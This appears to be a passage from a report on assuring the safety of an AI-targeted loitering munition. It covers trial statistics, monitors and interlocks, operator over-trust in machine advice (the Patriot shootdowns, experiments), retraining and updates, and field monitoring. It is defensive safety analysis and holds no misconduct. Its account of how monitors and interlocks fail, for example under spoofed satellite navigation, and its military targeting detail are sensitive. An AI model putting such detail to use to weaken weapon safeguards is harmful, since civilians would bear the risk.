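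This order is sensible because the lost-link response and the boundary protect people during the later flights. Both are usually ordinary code, so testers can pick out the difficult cases, such as a link that fails just as the munition reaches the boundary. The Army has not published the number of flights. One test engineer said things had gone "pretty well", which is encouraging but can't be used in a calculation. The munitions are due to reach soldiers by summer 2028, so the Army has time to collect more evidence than most urgent programmes can.

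### Before accepting "successfully tested"

People use the phrase "successful test" for very different things. dpa's *Successful test of German drone weapon “Virtus”* (2025) is about warheads at a Bavarian range. The Department of War applied the phrase to the Braker warhead and described two firings. Neither announcement was false, but an evaluator should first ask which part of the system the testers tried and what result would have counted as a failure. The testers should have defined failure in writing before the first launch, including whether a miss that lands harmlessly in a field counts as an unsafe attack.

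The evaluator then needs a list of every attempt, in order, with the software version, place, weather and crew. It must include munitions that failed to leave the tube and flights later declared invalid. If ten of the example munition's 60 flights never left the tube, the team has only 50 trials of its behaviour in the air, and the upper limit rises to 5.8%. If company engineers flew most of those 50, the results may not apply to soldiers with a week's training.

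To judge the learned component, the evaluator should ask what the camera saw besides the target. If there was only one vehicle on the range, a table of hits doesn't show whether the system can tell targets from other vehicles. The trial record should list every civilian vehicle in view, every wrong target the system proposed and every attack the operator stopped, because a rejected proposal is a near miss that a table of hits would leave out. It should also show where each munition came down.

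Somebody outside the programme should count the results again from the original video, for at least a sample of the trials. This is harder to arrange in the United States now that the Pentagon's test office has lost about half its staff.

If the evaluator gets only a press release about the trials, the duty holder should make the worst-case assumption about the recogniser, and either restrict the munition accordingly or rely on a safety monitor supported by separate evidence.

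## Limiting what the learned component can do

A duty holder who can't show that a recogniser is good enough can make the weapon's safety depend less on it. Britain's Military Aviation Authority recommends this approach in *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment*, an October 2025 notice about AI that can influence an aircraft's flight path, engines or safety features. The authority accepts that some risks will be hard to quantify, and says that it cannot yet prescribe a solution "without architectural mitigation", which means arranging the rest of the system so that the AI's errors do less harm.

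The authority recommends that early projects train a model on large, high-quality data sets and then keep it fixed. The model should operate only within defined limits, and designers can surround it with safety monitors built by traditional methods. Systems that adjust their own behaviour in use would bring "significant certification challenges" if they performed safety-related functions. With a munition that kept learning in flight, for example, nobody could say which version the 60 trial flights had tested.

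For drones that don't need full certification, the authority bases its level of scrutiny on the danger they pose to people. It expects adaptive drones to have too little evidence, and suggests compensating with safety nets, manual overrides, kill switches or restrictions on use.

All of this is guidance, and the authority does not mention weapons or targets. A recogniser that steers a munition influences its flight path, so the notice appears to apply. But the authority was mainly concerned with hazards of flight, and a munition that flies correctly can still hit a civilian vehicle.

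### What a monitor can check

The Adelard templates by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) include a design for such monitors, with separate guards for the environment, the health of the learned component and the system's behaviour. An environment guard might be a photocell that detects when it is too dark to fly. A health guard might alter an image slightly several times and check whether the network's answer stays the same. A behaviour guard checks whether an output is within permitted limits, such as a maximum speed. When a guard detects a problem, conventional software takes a recovery action, such as slowing down or breaking off.

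Bloomfield and colleagues keep machine learning out of the guards, because a team needs more confidence in a guard than in the component it checks. This is easy when the guard is a photocell and much harder when it must detect subtle changes in a scene. Engineers can train a network to report its own confidence, but the number is not a probability, so the team has to test which values are too low, and test again whenever the model changes. If the network labels an unfamiliar excavator as an armoured vehicle, it may give the same wrong answer for every altered image, and the health guard will then detect nothing.

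Guards can also be too strict. A ground vehicle that halts at every doubtful reading may strand its crew's supplies under fire, and soldiers will look for a way to switch the guard off.

### Interlocks, boundaries and stop commands

Designers have used most of the following devices on conventional weapons and vehicles for a long time.

| Device | Hazard it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fuze and arming interlocks | Explosion in storage, in the tube or near the crew | An armed munition attacking the wrong vehicle |
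| Geographic boundary | Attack or crash outside the approved area | Civilians inside the area, and false position data |
| Lost-link behaviour | Attack without supervision | A link that half works |
| Time limit | Attack on outdated information | People who arrive before the time runs out |
| Speed and separation limits for ground vehicles | Running people over | People the sensor can't detect, and the vehicle's gun |
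| Stop command | Errors that somebody notices in time | Errors that nobody notices, or that occur when the link is jammed |

Fuzes have the most mature protection. The American design standard, MIL-STD-1316, requires at least two independent safety features that respond to different physical conditions. A tube-launched munition might arm only after the jolt of launch followed by several seconds of fast airflow. Dropping the crate produces a jolt but no airflow, so the warhead stays unarmed. The recogniser has no part in arming, so its errors can't defeat these safety features. But once the warhead has armed, the fuze doesn't prevent the munition from attacking the wrong target, such as a tractor instead of a tank.

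A geographic boundary needs a margin because an aircraft can't turn instantly. Suppose the example munition flies at 30 metres per second, takes two seconds to react and turns with a radius of 160 metres. It could travel 60 + 160 = 220 metres past the point where it detected the boundary. With a position error of 20 metres, the software boundary has to be 240 metres inside the real one. If jamming blocks satellite navigation and the position error grows by one metre per second, the error alone exceeds that margin after about four minutes. The munition should therefore abandon its attack after a short time without a reliable position.

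A lost-link function can fail when communications are only partly lost. According to Air Combat Command's *RQ-4B Accident Investigation Report Released*, a control workstation for a large American reconnaissance drone locked up in August 2021, and the drone had to return to its base in North Dakota on a preprogrammed route. The return function depended on a complete break in communications, but the pilot had not cut the ground link in time, so the drone did not descend as planned and crashed in a field.

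Something similar could happen to the munition if the operator's picture froze while the link still carried commands. The operator might confirm a vehicle that had driven off ten seconds earlier and, at 50 km/h, was about 140 metres away. Designers can prevent this by timestamping every picture and making the munition reject any confirmation that refers to a picture more than half a second old. Tests of lost-link behaviour, such as the US Army's at Yuma, should include frozen screens as well as dead links.

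A time limit is easier to assure because the clock doesn't rely on a camera and can't be jammed. But it gives only modest protection. If civilian vehicles reach a track on average once every two hours, there is still a 15% chance that one will arrive within the munition's 20-minute limit.

On a ground vehicle, a laser scanner can trigger the brakes for any solid object within the stopping distance, without identifying it. Factories use this method to protect workers from mobile machines. In a field, the scanner will stop the vehicle for tall grass and may miss a soldier lying in a ditch. Limiting the vehicle to walking pace near troops is cruder but harder to defeat. Both measures limit only the vehicle's movement, so they don't prevent it from shooting someone while stationary.

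Designers can make a ground vehicle stop whenever it loses a signal, so that jamming halts it instead of disabling the stop button, but an enemy can then halt it in the open. A munition can't just stop, so its operator needs time to divert it. If the video takes half a second to arrive, the operator two seconds to react, the command another half second to arrive and the munition three seconds to steer clear, the command can't protect a child who comes into view less than six seconds before impact.

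### How much an interlock can contribute

After 60 clean flights, the munition's unsafe rate could still be as high as 4.9%. Suppose the designers then add an interlock, not used in those flights, that allows an attack only inside a mapped area the army has closed to civilians. In the worst case, 4.9% of launches produce an unsafe proposal that the operator doesn't stop. If the interlock fails to block 1% of these, the rate of unsafe attacks is 0.0487 × 0.01, or about one in 2,050 launches, which meets the target of one in 1,000.

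In general, the rate of unsafe attacks is *P*(*E*) × *P*(*F* | *E*), where *E* is an unsafe proposal that reaches the interlock and *F* is the interlock's failure to block it. The second factor is the interlock's failure rate in flights where the recogniser has erred. If it is 10% instead of 1%, about one launch in 205 results in an unsafe attack, nearly five times the rate the safety target allows. To meet the target, the interlock may fail in at most 2.05% of the flights where the recogniser has erred.

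An interlock that fails 1% of the time on average can still fail far more often when it matters. In this invented example, jamming affects 4% of flights.

| Flights | Share of flights | Recogniser errs | Interlock fails | Both happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jammed | 4% | 60% | 20% | 12% |
| Not jammed | 96% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| All | 100% | 4.9% | 1.0% | 0.49% |

The true rate is one unsafe attack in 206 launches, whereas multiplying the two averages gives one in about 2,050. Nearly all of the unsafe attacks happen under jamming. False navigation signals could cause these attacks by drawing the munition over a busy road, where there are many more civilian vehicles for the recogniser to misidentify. The same signals would make the munition appear to be inside the closed area, so the interlock would permit the attack.

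Shared sensors create the same kind of dependence. If the interlock uses the munition's camera to check that a vehicle is large enough to be a tank, low sun or a dirty lens can mislead both the interlock and the recogniser. Bloomfield and colleagues warn about a sensor and guard that rely on similar input data. They calculate that five independent sensors, each with 90% precision and recall, would reach 99.1% by majority vote. But all five might miss a kind of object that was absent from all their training data.

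The usual remedy is to give the interlock its own source of information, as fuze designers do. Time since launch, compass heading and airspeed give a rough position without relying on satellites or the camera. The team can then test the real interlock on a bench by feeding it false satellite signals along with recorded cases in which the recogniser erred. If the interlock blocks all of 145 independent cases, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is just under 2.05%. Combined with the limit from the flights, this gives a limit that holds with at least 90% confidence, as long as the bench cases resemble the jamming crews will face. The bench tests use no munitions, so they are much cheaper than the 2,995 clean flights the team would otherwise need.

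The interlock must also cover the right hazard. If one unsafe proposal in five involves something inside the closed area, such as a friendly vehicle or a farmer who ignored the closure, the interlock will permit the attack even when it works perfectly. That leaves about one unsafe attack in 100 launches. The 1% in the first calculation must therefore include every unsafe proposal the interlock could never stop, as well as its breakdowns.

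### The Patriot losses

The operator's confirmation is the other obvious safeguard. The 60 flights already included an operator, so the team can't reduce the 4.9% further to account for the operator's vigilance. It would need separate evidence that operators catch wrong proposals, and the history of the Patriot air defence system is discouraging. Patriot used written rules rather than a learned component, but its crews also had to decide quickly whether to act on a machine's classification.

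In March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that had appeared on the battery crew's display as a missile coming straight at them. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004) reports that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They checked for an automatic identification signal and received none, most likely because the Tornado's transponder had lost power without the aircrew being warned. The battery had not loaded the codes for an alternative signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it contacted headquarters through another battery's radio.

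The army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and gave them little practice in spotting false alarms. The British board of inquiry thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited. American investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The crew had the authority to hold fire, but almost no independent information that would have given them a reason to.

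Less than two weeks later, Patriot missiles killed Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that the military investigation attributed the loss to operators at two batteries. *U.S. Super Hornet Shot Down in Friendly Fire Over Red Sea* (The Aviationist, 2024) adds that one battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile, and then a second battery did too. The operators took the second report as confirmation, and the command centre authorised the launch. The agreement between the reports was weak evidence because the same kind of system had produced both.

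The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success but criticised its largely automatic operation. Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had misclassified one sortie in 10,000, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, and a crew that trusted every alarm would have been wrong nearly a third of the time. The board wanted operators to have more control, which it recognised would require different software, displays and training.

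People can also reject a machine's output when it is right. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

### Experiments on people checking machines

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 people played drone operators. Each participant saw a quick series of images marked as enemy or civilian, then had to remember how one of them had been marked. A robot gave a random opinion, and the participant could change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from an initial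 72.1% to 53.8%.

These participants were not trained operators, and the researchers did not try to reproduce military procedures. The mark had also disappeared by the time the robot spoke, so participants could not look at it again. Their situation was more like that of a munition operator who glimpses a vehicle before it drives behind trees than that of one who can keep watching a tank in the open.

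Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 young members of the public to identify pictured aircraft as friend or enemy. Participants had a guide to the distinguishing features, so they could check the answer themselves. They had seven or ten seconds to answer, then received advice that the researchers described as coming from an AI or a human analyst. In the easier rounds, when the AI's advice was wrong, the estimated chance of switching to the wrong answer, adjusted for participants' background, was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

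The cadets' figure is close to the one in ten that the munition's safety team assumed for operators, but it can't directly replace that assumption. It counts only people who changed their answer, so it leaves out anyone who had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. The cadets also answered before seeing the advice, while the munition's operator sees the recogniser's suggestion from the start. And they switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, even though that description didn't affect whether the advice was right. A commander who tells crews that their recogniser has passed its trials may therefore make them worse at checking it.

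Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This figure probably overstates distrust because, judging by the number of trials, it seems to include people who already had the right answer and so had no reason to switch.

*Black Box Warfare*, the largest military study, tested a replica of a real targeting system on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*. Co-author Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, explains that participants were less willing to approve a strike based on the AI system's information than one based on information from intelligence officers, especially when many civilians might die. More detailed information removed the difference. He warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. It measured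 willingness to approve a strike, and approving fewer strikes does not necessarily mean rejecting the mistaken ones.

In simulations for the Australian Army Research Centre, people sometimes appeared to give an AI tool's data no weight. The experiments therefore don't support a general rule that people defer to machines or that they distrust them. A safety team can't use a figure from any of these studies for its own operators, and has to measure how they perform with the actual display.

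### When confirmation counts as evidence

Operator confirmation is a useful safeguard if the operator can see enough to make a separate judgement, has time to make it, and can reject a proposal without penalty. The display could hide the recogniser's label until the operator has classified the vehicle, and the system could permit an attack only when the two classifications agree. This takes a few extra seconds, but it prevents the label from shaping the operator's first impression.

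Realistic tests are long because wrong proposals should be about as rare in them as they are in use. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people wrongly defer to a system more often when it is consistently accurate, so people may supervise a better recogniser less carefully. In the earlier simulator test, operators rejected all 29 wrong proposals. If only one proposal in 50 is wrong, instructors must show 1,450 to include 29 wrong ones. At ten seconds each, that takes about four hours, which instructors should divide among several crews.

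The simulator should also give operators no more time than they would have in combat. Evidence on time pressure is thin, and some of it comes from medicine. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI-assisted pathology, time pressure did not make people follow wrong AI advice more often, but it appeared to increase the harm that wrong advice did to their performance. If munition operators stop catching errors when they have less than five seconds, the software should refuse any confirmation within five seconds of the proposal. A crew that needs to fire faster would not be using the safeguard that the team tested.

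When the link fails, the operator can't confirm the recogniser's proposals. Over quiet farmland, with two civilian vehicles per flight and a recogniser that wrongly proposes one in 400 of them, a munition that attacked without an operator would make about 5 unsafe attacks per 1,000 launches, five times the safety target. The example munition avoids this by breaking off if the link drops before the final dive. But a buyer may want it to carry on alone, because resistance to jamming is one of the main reasons for putting a recogniser in a munition. The safety case for that mode then has to show that the recogniser and interlocks meet the safety target without the operator.

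### The judgement that remains

Conventional monitors can check a munition's position, its flight time and whether somebody has pressed a button, but not whether the lorry below is a lawful target. Bloomfield and colleagues note that a behaviour guard is not feasible for every behaviour, particularly a complex one whose permitted range is hard to define. They add that some behaviours are acceptable only in certain circumstances, such as a speed that is safe only in good weather. Engineers can lower a speed limit in bad weather, but no similar adjustment works for a dive onto a lorry, because the flight path is the same whether the lorry carries shells or refugees.

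A second recogniser would probably share some of the first one's errors. Engineers could add simple tests of size, heat or speed, which would rule out a bicycle but not a large tractor. The duty holder can also confine the weapon to places where nearly everything it might attack is military, such as open sea during a naval battle or land that civilians have left. The weapon would then encounter fewer protected people and objects, although soldiers who surrender are protected there too.

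The safety case should state who or what judges whether a target can lawfully be attacked in each mode of the weapon. In the example munition, the operator makes this judgement in a few seconds from compressed video. If the army later allowed attacks without a link to the operator, a recogniser would have to make the judgement without having been trained to do so. The people who labelled its training images recorded the type of each vehicle, but had no way to record whether a soldier could lawfully attack it at that moment.

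## Keeping the case current after fielding

A duty holder approves the example munition for one version of its recogniser and one set of conditions, and either can change within weeks of the first delivery. The supplier might retrain the network, a brigade might move to another region, or the enemy might build better decoys. The munition may look the same to its crews throughout, so somebody has to watch for these changes.

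### What makes an approved case out of date

| Change | Why the old evidence may not apply | How somebody would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained recogniser | Any of its outputs may have changed | Build label and the supplier's release notes |
| New camera or processor | The same network receives different images or calculates less precisely | Parts list, and a rerun of stored images on the new hardware |
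| New theatre | Vehicles, buildings and light differ from the training images | Deployment orders, and more proposals that operators reject |
| Decoys or jamming | The enemy has changed what the camera sees or cut the link | Falling hit rate, lost links and crews' reports |
| Crews trained differently | New operators may catch fewer errors than those in the trials | Training records, and the time operators take to confirm |

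The first three changes are usually documented. The enemy doesn't announce a new decoy, so the team has to infer it from results. Changes among crews can be just as hard to detect. If operators reject fewer proposals than they did last month, the recogniser may have improved or the operators may have stopped checking it. Instructors can find out which by repeating the simulator test with the same crews.

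Moving a recogniser to a new theatre can affect its performance immediately. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan ran Project Maven, an early Pentagon programme that used learned software to find objects in drone video. In December 2017 he told Defense One that the first five days in a new place were important for refining the algorithm, because the place might have unfamiliar animals, more scrub or fewer buildings. Maven's software assisted analysts and did not guide weapons, but a munition's recogniser would face the same differences in surroundings.

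British guidance covers some of these changes better than others. The Ministry of Defence's *SMP13. In-Service Safety Management System* (2021) says a team should review its safety arrangements when the equipment is modified, when its use or the law changes, and on disposal. A new enemy decoy does not clearly fit any of these, although the guidance separately requires teams to manage new risks from changes in the operating environment. *JSP 815 Element 7* has a wider trigger, a "material change" in the understanding, risk profile, design or operation of the equipment. A decoy that fools the recogniser changes the team's understanding of the munition, so the safety case needs an update even though nobody has modified the munition.

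The ministry also wants reviews at least every two years to check that the assumptions in the case still hold. If the supplier updates the recogniser every four weeks, it could release 26 versions between reviews. A two-year interval suits equipment that ages slowly, but for the recogniser these reviews can only be a backup to more frequent checks.

*JSP 815 Element 7* says monitoring is especially important for equipment bought urgently, because the forces may have accepted extra risk for one operation and then carry it over when they keep the equipment permanently. The Nimrod's refuelling system is an example of the possible consequences.

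### The British rules for updates

Under JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence requires teams to test both the existing and the new behaviour of an AI component after they update it, for example by repeating old test cases (regression testing) and adding new ones. The tests are meant to show that the update did what they intended and did not cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a component loses skills it learned earlier.

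If the new training images show only armoured vehicles under camouflage nets, the network may get worse at recognising buses, and nothing in the training will correct this. Developers usually mix in old images to reduce this effect, but they still have to test for it.

Retraining can make a recogniser worse at one type of vehicle without changing its total error rate. Version 3 of the munition's recogniser made 4 wrong proposals among 4,000 civilian vehicles. Suppose that version 4, retrained to find vehicles under nets, also makes 4, but all of them are buses, which version 3 had always recognised. If the test set contains 100 buses, the error rate for buses has risen from zero to 4%, which is 16 times the limit of one in 400. The team should therefore compare the two versions vehicle by vehicle and set an error limit for each common type. It also needs new images of civilian vehicles under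 nets and tarpaulins, because the old test set doesn't measure how well version 4 handles them.

Before anyone reuses or retrains a model, the person who owns the risk must be satisfied that they have enough information to understand the model, including its assumptions, dependencies, known weaknesses and operating limits. A unit that retrains a purchased recogniser without this information may not know which skills to check afterwards. Foreign export controls can also stop the ministry from modifying a model it has bought, so the ministry asks teams to assess restrictions on data and algorithms as well as on the finished model.

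Changes to the hardware and software around the model count too. If the manufacturer fits a new processor or operating system, the team must show that the recogniser still performs satisfactorily. If the recogniser was tested on a different system, the team must analyse and address the differences between the two systems. Users must take part in testing software updates and retrained systems. This is useful because a crew may notice that version 4 produces proposals faster than they can check them.

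The Ministry of Defence is wary of continuous software delivery, in which developers plan and write the next release while others are still testing and monitoring earlier ones, because shortcuts can accumulate until they are expensive to fix. It does not forbid the practice, and it lets each project decide how much regression testing to do and how often to monitor the system. But its general safety rules, in JSP 815 Element 4, require all significant changes to equipment to go through evaluation, risk assessment and approval before anyone implements them. A team therefore can't issue a significantly changed version to every unit and gather the evidence later, unless the duty holder has approved that arrangement and its risks.

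### A template for arguing about change

Bloomfield and colleagues provide an argument template for this stage, developed around an autonomous vehicle. The top claim is that the system will remain safe. The template divides this into three narrower claims: the agreed changes are the right ones, the team will implement and deploy them correctly, and the organisation's arrangements for handling change are adequate.

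The claim about agreed changes requires the team to assess how version 4 of the recogniser affects the rest of the munition. Better detection under nets may produce more proposals per flight and leave the operator less time for each. The evidence for correct implementation would include the regression results and a check that every munition received the right file. For the organisation's arrangements, the team would show that somebody regularly reads incident reports, looks for new threats and has the authority to act on what they find. These arrangements must handle an attack or component failure at once, a security update within a normal development cycle, and a change in the law over a longer period.

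The template separates learned components from conventional ones because the usual engineering processes can cover changes to conventional software. In a worked diagram, evidence resolves the doubt about conventional changes but leaves open whether the team has re-tested the learned component enough. Showing that remaining doubt is more useful to a duty holder than claiming that the team has completed all its tests.

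Bloomfield and colleagues also want the team to compare the risk of an update with the risk of doing without it. An incident in the 1991 Gulf War shows how high the risk of doing without can be. The Patriot's software had a small timing error that grew the longer a battery ran without a restart. Israeli users reported the problem on 11 February, according to a 1992 investigation by the US General Accounting Office, and the US Army released a correction on 16 February. On 25 February a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, which had run for more than 100 hours, looked for an incoming Scud nearly 700 metres from the right place and did not fire. The missile killed 28 American soldiers, and the corrected software reached Dhahran the next day.

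The Army had also warned users that "very long run times" could cause trouble, but it had not said how long was too long. Restarting the system would have reset the clock, so an instruction to restart every few hours could have protected the battery until the update arrived.

For changes whose effects are hard to predict, the template recommends a phased release, starting with limited use. Several versions may then be in service at once, so the team has to check that they work safely together. For example, a crew might take munitions from another unit and find that a label on the screen means something slightly different.

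The template lists a possible objection that changes may be too frequent for the process. The proposed answers are to monitor performance continually and to define acceptable ranges for the system's parameters. Ranges suit a setting such as maximum speed, but limits on measured behaviour would be more useful for a neural network. The researchers discussed their templates at workshops with defence staff and outside experts, but these can't show how well the change template works on a fleet at war.

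### How often updates arrive

The United States requires frequent software releases from programmes on its software acquisition pathway. Under the Department of Defense instruction, these programmes must show that their software works in operational use within a year of first committing money to develop it. They must then deliver new capabilities at least once a year, and the department encourages faster delivery where practical. For software embedded in a larger system, such as a munition, the yearly requirement applies only after the forces have accepted that system for operations, according to Defense Acquisition University's *Software Acquisition*.

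In March 2025, a memo from Hegseth made this pathway the preferred route for all software development in business systems and weapon programmes, according to AFCEA's *DoD Reaffirms Software Acquisition Pathway Use*. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Modern Software Acquisition to Speed Delivery, Boost Warfighter Lethality* promises a first usable product in less than a year. The department has also updated its testing advice, with guidebooks on continuously delivered software in January 2025 and on AI-enabled systems in February 2025 (Defense Acquisition University, *Policies and Guides Change Log*).

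A trial of several weeks fits easily between releases at the yearly minimum, but programmes may release software much more often. Directive 3000.09 slows this for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons by requiring regression tests after software changes to check that critical safety features still work. An approved autonomous weapon may also need a new senior review if its algorithms, mission, environment, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. As a semi-autonomous weapon, the example munition would not need the senior review, but it would still need the regression tests.

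In Ukraine, the pace of change depends largely on the enemy. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in March 2024 that Excalibur, a satellite-guided artillery shell, hit its targets about 70% of the time when Ukrainian forces first used it. Six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming, the figure was 6%. He thought a new weapon worked at its best for about two weeks before countermeasures appeared. When Britain announced a technology agreement with Ukraine in June 2025, its government said the average cycle of change at the front was six weeks.

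These figures describe how quickly weapons lose their advantage, not how often developers release new versions of a learned component. Many updates that counter jamming change a radio frequency, an antenna or the navigation software, but not the recogniser. The safety team can then repeat the tests of lost-link behaviour and geographic boundaries without retesting the recogniser on thousands of images of farm vehicles. If an update counters jamming by letting the recogniser finish an attack without the operator, the recogniser needs new evidence even if its software is identical. There is little public evidence on how often Ukrainian units retrain recognisers, so an interval of a few weeks is only a planning assumption, though a reasonable one.

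### When updates overtake the trials

Suppose the supplier of the example munition delivers version 4 at the start of week 1 and a new version every four weeks after that. The test team flies ten times a week, so a campaign of 60 flights takes six weeks. After 24 weeks, the supplier has delivered six versions (4 to 9), and the team has finished four campaigns.

| Version tested | Campaign ends after | Version then in use, if units install each one at once |
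|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 weeks | 5 |
| 5 | 12 weeks | 7, just arriving |
| 6 | 18 weeks | 8 |
| 7 | 24 weeks | 10, just arriving |

Each test campaign takes six weeks and each version lasts four, so every result arrives after units have stopped using the version it describes, and the backlog grows by one version every 12 weeks. A second test team would remove the backlog but not the delay. The team can't simply pool the campaigns, because that would assume the four versions behave alike, which the tests are supposed to check. If they did behave alike and all 240 flights were clean, the upper limit on the unsafe rate would fall from 4.9% to about 1.2%.

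The simplest remedy is to update less often. If the supplier delivered a version every 12 weeks and units received it only after six weeks of trials, every version in use would have finished its trials but would be between 6 and 18 weeks old. The munition would then be out of date for most of its service against an enemy who adapts in six weeks.

A lower hit rate can reduce safety as well as combat performance. Suppose new decoys cut a munition's hit rate from 70% to 35%. To hit 70 vehicles, the army would have to launch about 200 munitions instead of 100. Even if each launch were as safe as before, the army would expect twice as many unsafe attacks. Units might also switch to artillery, which could be worse for people nearby. A safety team that counts only unsafe attacks per launch would miss both effects.

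Replaying recorded images is much faster. The team could run a new version on the recorded images of the 4,000 civilian vehicles in a day or two and then fly ten live flights in a week, so most updates would reach units in under two weeks and combat performance would suffer little. The live flights would check that the camera, processor and network still work together, but ten clean flights leave an upper limit of 26% on the failure rate, so they can't rule out even a fairly common fault. Nearly all the evidence would come from the recordings, which were made before the enemy's latest decoys existed.

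A recorded test also becomes less reliable the more it is reused. A recogniser that wrongly proposed exactly one in 400 vehicles would have about a 3% chance of passing with 4 errors or fewer. If the supplier submitted six different versions this poor, the chance of at least one passing would be about 16%. The team should therefore replace some of the images each month.

The duty holder could instead approve certain changes in advance. American regulators similarly let makers of medical devices with learned software submit a plan that describes future changes and how they will test them. For the munition, the plan might allow retraining on new images of the same six types of armoured vehicle, with the same camera and processor, as long as the new version passes fixed limits for each type of civilian vehicle. Adding a seventh target type or letting the munition attack without the operator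 would need new approval from the duty holder.

Routine updates would then take days, while new targets and modes would have to wait. The main safety risk is a gap in the tests. If nobody had thought of tracked excavators when the duty holder signed the plan, successive versions could pass without anyone checking how they treat excavators. The permission should therefore expire after a few months, and lapse immediately if an incident reveals a type of error that the tests did not cover.

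Restricting the use of a new version gives the team more time. One company might receive version 4 to use on land that the army has closed to civilians, while everyone else keeps version 3. *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy* (Barker, Groom and Hussain, 2025) proposes something similar for uncrewed vessels, assuring them in increments and gradually widening the operations they are permitted to carry out. If the company launched 50 munitions a week without an unsafe attack, it would have 300 clean launches after six weeks, enough to bring the upper limit on the rate of unsafe attacks down to 1%, provided somebody knew how every launch ended.

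Restricting the newer version to one area protects civilians better than the other remedies, at least while the restriction holds, but units elsewhere must keep fighting with the older version. The army also has to manage two versions, and a crew could load the wrong one. The launcher can reduce that risk by reading the version label and blocking the launch of a restricted munition outside its area.

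A sensible arrangement for the example munition would combine these remedies. Retraining within the approved plan would require the replay and ten flights, followed by a few weeks of restricted use. Larger changes would require a full campaign. The replay would probably catch old errors that returned, and the restriction would limit the harm from unforeseen ones. Commanders under heavy pressure will want to shorten the restricted period first, but it is the part they should be most reluctant to give up.

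### Updating the case from field data

Operational use can produce far more evidence than a trial. In 2015 the safety researchers Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed dynamic safety cases, in which data from use continually update the argument and the team's confidence in it. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, takes a similar approach, using safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds tied to particular claims. If a measurement crosses its threshold, the claim may be false and someone has to investigate.

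For the example munition, the team should record at least the following for each launch:

- the version, place, time, weather and state of the data link
- the number of civilian vehicles in view and every wrong proposal
- how long the operator took, and what the operator decided
- any departure from the operating limits, and where the munition came down

The number of civilian vehicles can reveal a change unrelated to the software. If farmers return to their land and the camera records six vehicles per flight instead of two, the expected rate of unsafe attacks triples. Under the team's earlier assumptions about the recogniser and the operator, it rises from 0.5 to 1.5 per 1,000 launches, which is above the target of one.

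Setting a threshold means choosing between false alarms and missed problems. With 200 launches a month and two civilian vehicles per flight, a recogniser exactly at its limit would average one wrong proposal a month.

| Threshold for an investigation | Chance of an alarm in a month, recogniser at its limit | Chance of an alarm in a month, three times worse |
|---|---|---|
| 3 wrong proposals | 8% | 58% |
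| 4 wrong proposals | 2% | 35% |

Neither threshold is very good. With the lower one, a recogniser that had become three times worse would still go unnoticed in more than four months out of ten. The team could use the lower threshold to start a review of the video, which takes a few hours, and keep the higher one for restricting use. It should also keep running totals, because a small excess each month becomes clear over several months.

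The team has to agree separate thresholds for unsafe attacks before fielding. At the target rate of one unsafe attack per 1,000 launches, a month of 200 launches would have an 18% chance of at least one and less than a 2% chance of two or more. A single unsafe attack therefore does not prove that the munition's rate is above the target. The team should investigate every unsafe attack at once and might suspend the munition after two in a month. It should suspend the munition after one if the cause could easily recur, such as the system accepting a confirmation made on a frozen picture.

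All of this is harder in war than it is for a fleet of cars. The munition destroys itself and any data aboard, so the main record is whatever video reached the operator. When jamming cuts the link, the recording stops too, so the missing flights are likely to be among the most dangerous. Suppose the team has complete recordings of 160 launches out of 200, and none shows an unsafe attack. If the other 40 had all ended in unsafe attacks, the true rate would be 20%. That is very unlikely, but the recordings alone can't exclude it. It can help to have the munition send a short report of its position, version and intended target just before the final dive.

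The most serious errors may be recorded as successes. If the recogniser mistakes a bus for a troop carrier and the operator agrees, the log will show a confirmed target and a hit. Nobody can inspect the wreck behind enemy lines, and the operator has little reason to doubt the result. The team could have a sample of recordings reviewed by people who do not know what the operator decided, then compare their findings with later reconnaissance and with reports from residents or aid organisations. Some errors will still go undetected, so the field data give only a lower limit on the harm.

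Secrecy slows the return of data to the developers. The Ministry of Defence requires a model trained on classified data to carry at least the same classification as the data, and perhaps a higher one if the combined data reveal more than the separate items. A small supplier without cleared staff might be unable to see video of its own product failing. The ministry could review the recordings itself and send the supplier newly staged images of the same kind of scene, though this would be somewhat slower and less accurate.

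No armed force appears to have published a trial of a continually updated safety case on a weapon. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded the nearest example through its Assured Autonomy programme. Researchers including Denney and Pai applied the method to an aircraft that used a learned component to follow the centreline while taxiing. The task was civil, and the researchers could compare the component's estimate with the aircraft's true position. A munition team usually has no such reference, so the aircraft is a weak precedent for the hardest part of the team's problem.

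### Incidents, earlier versions and withdrawal

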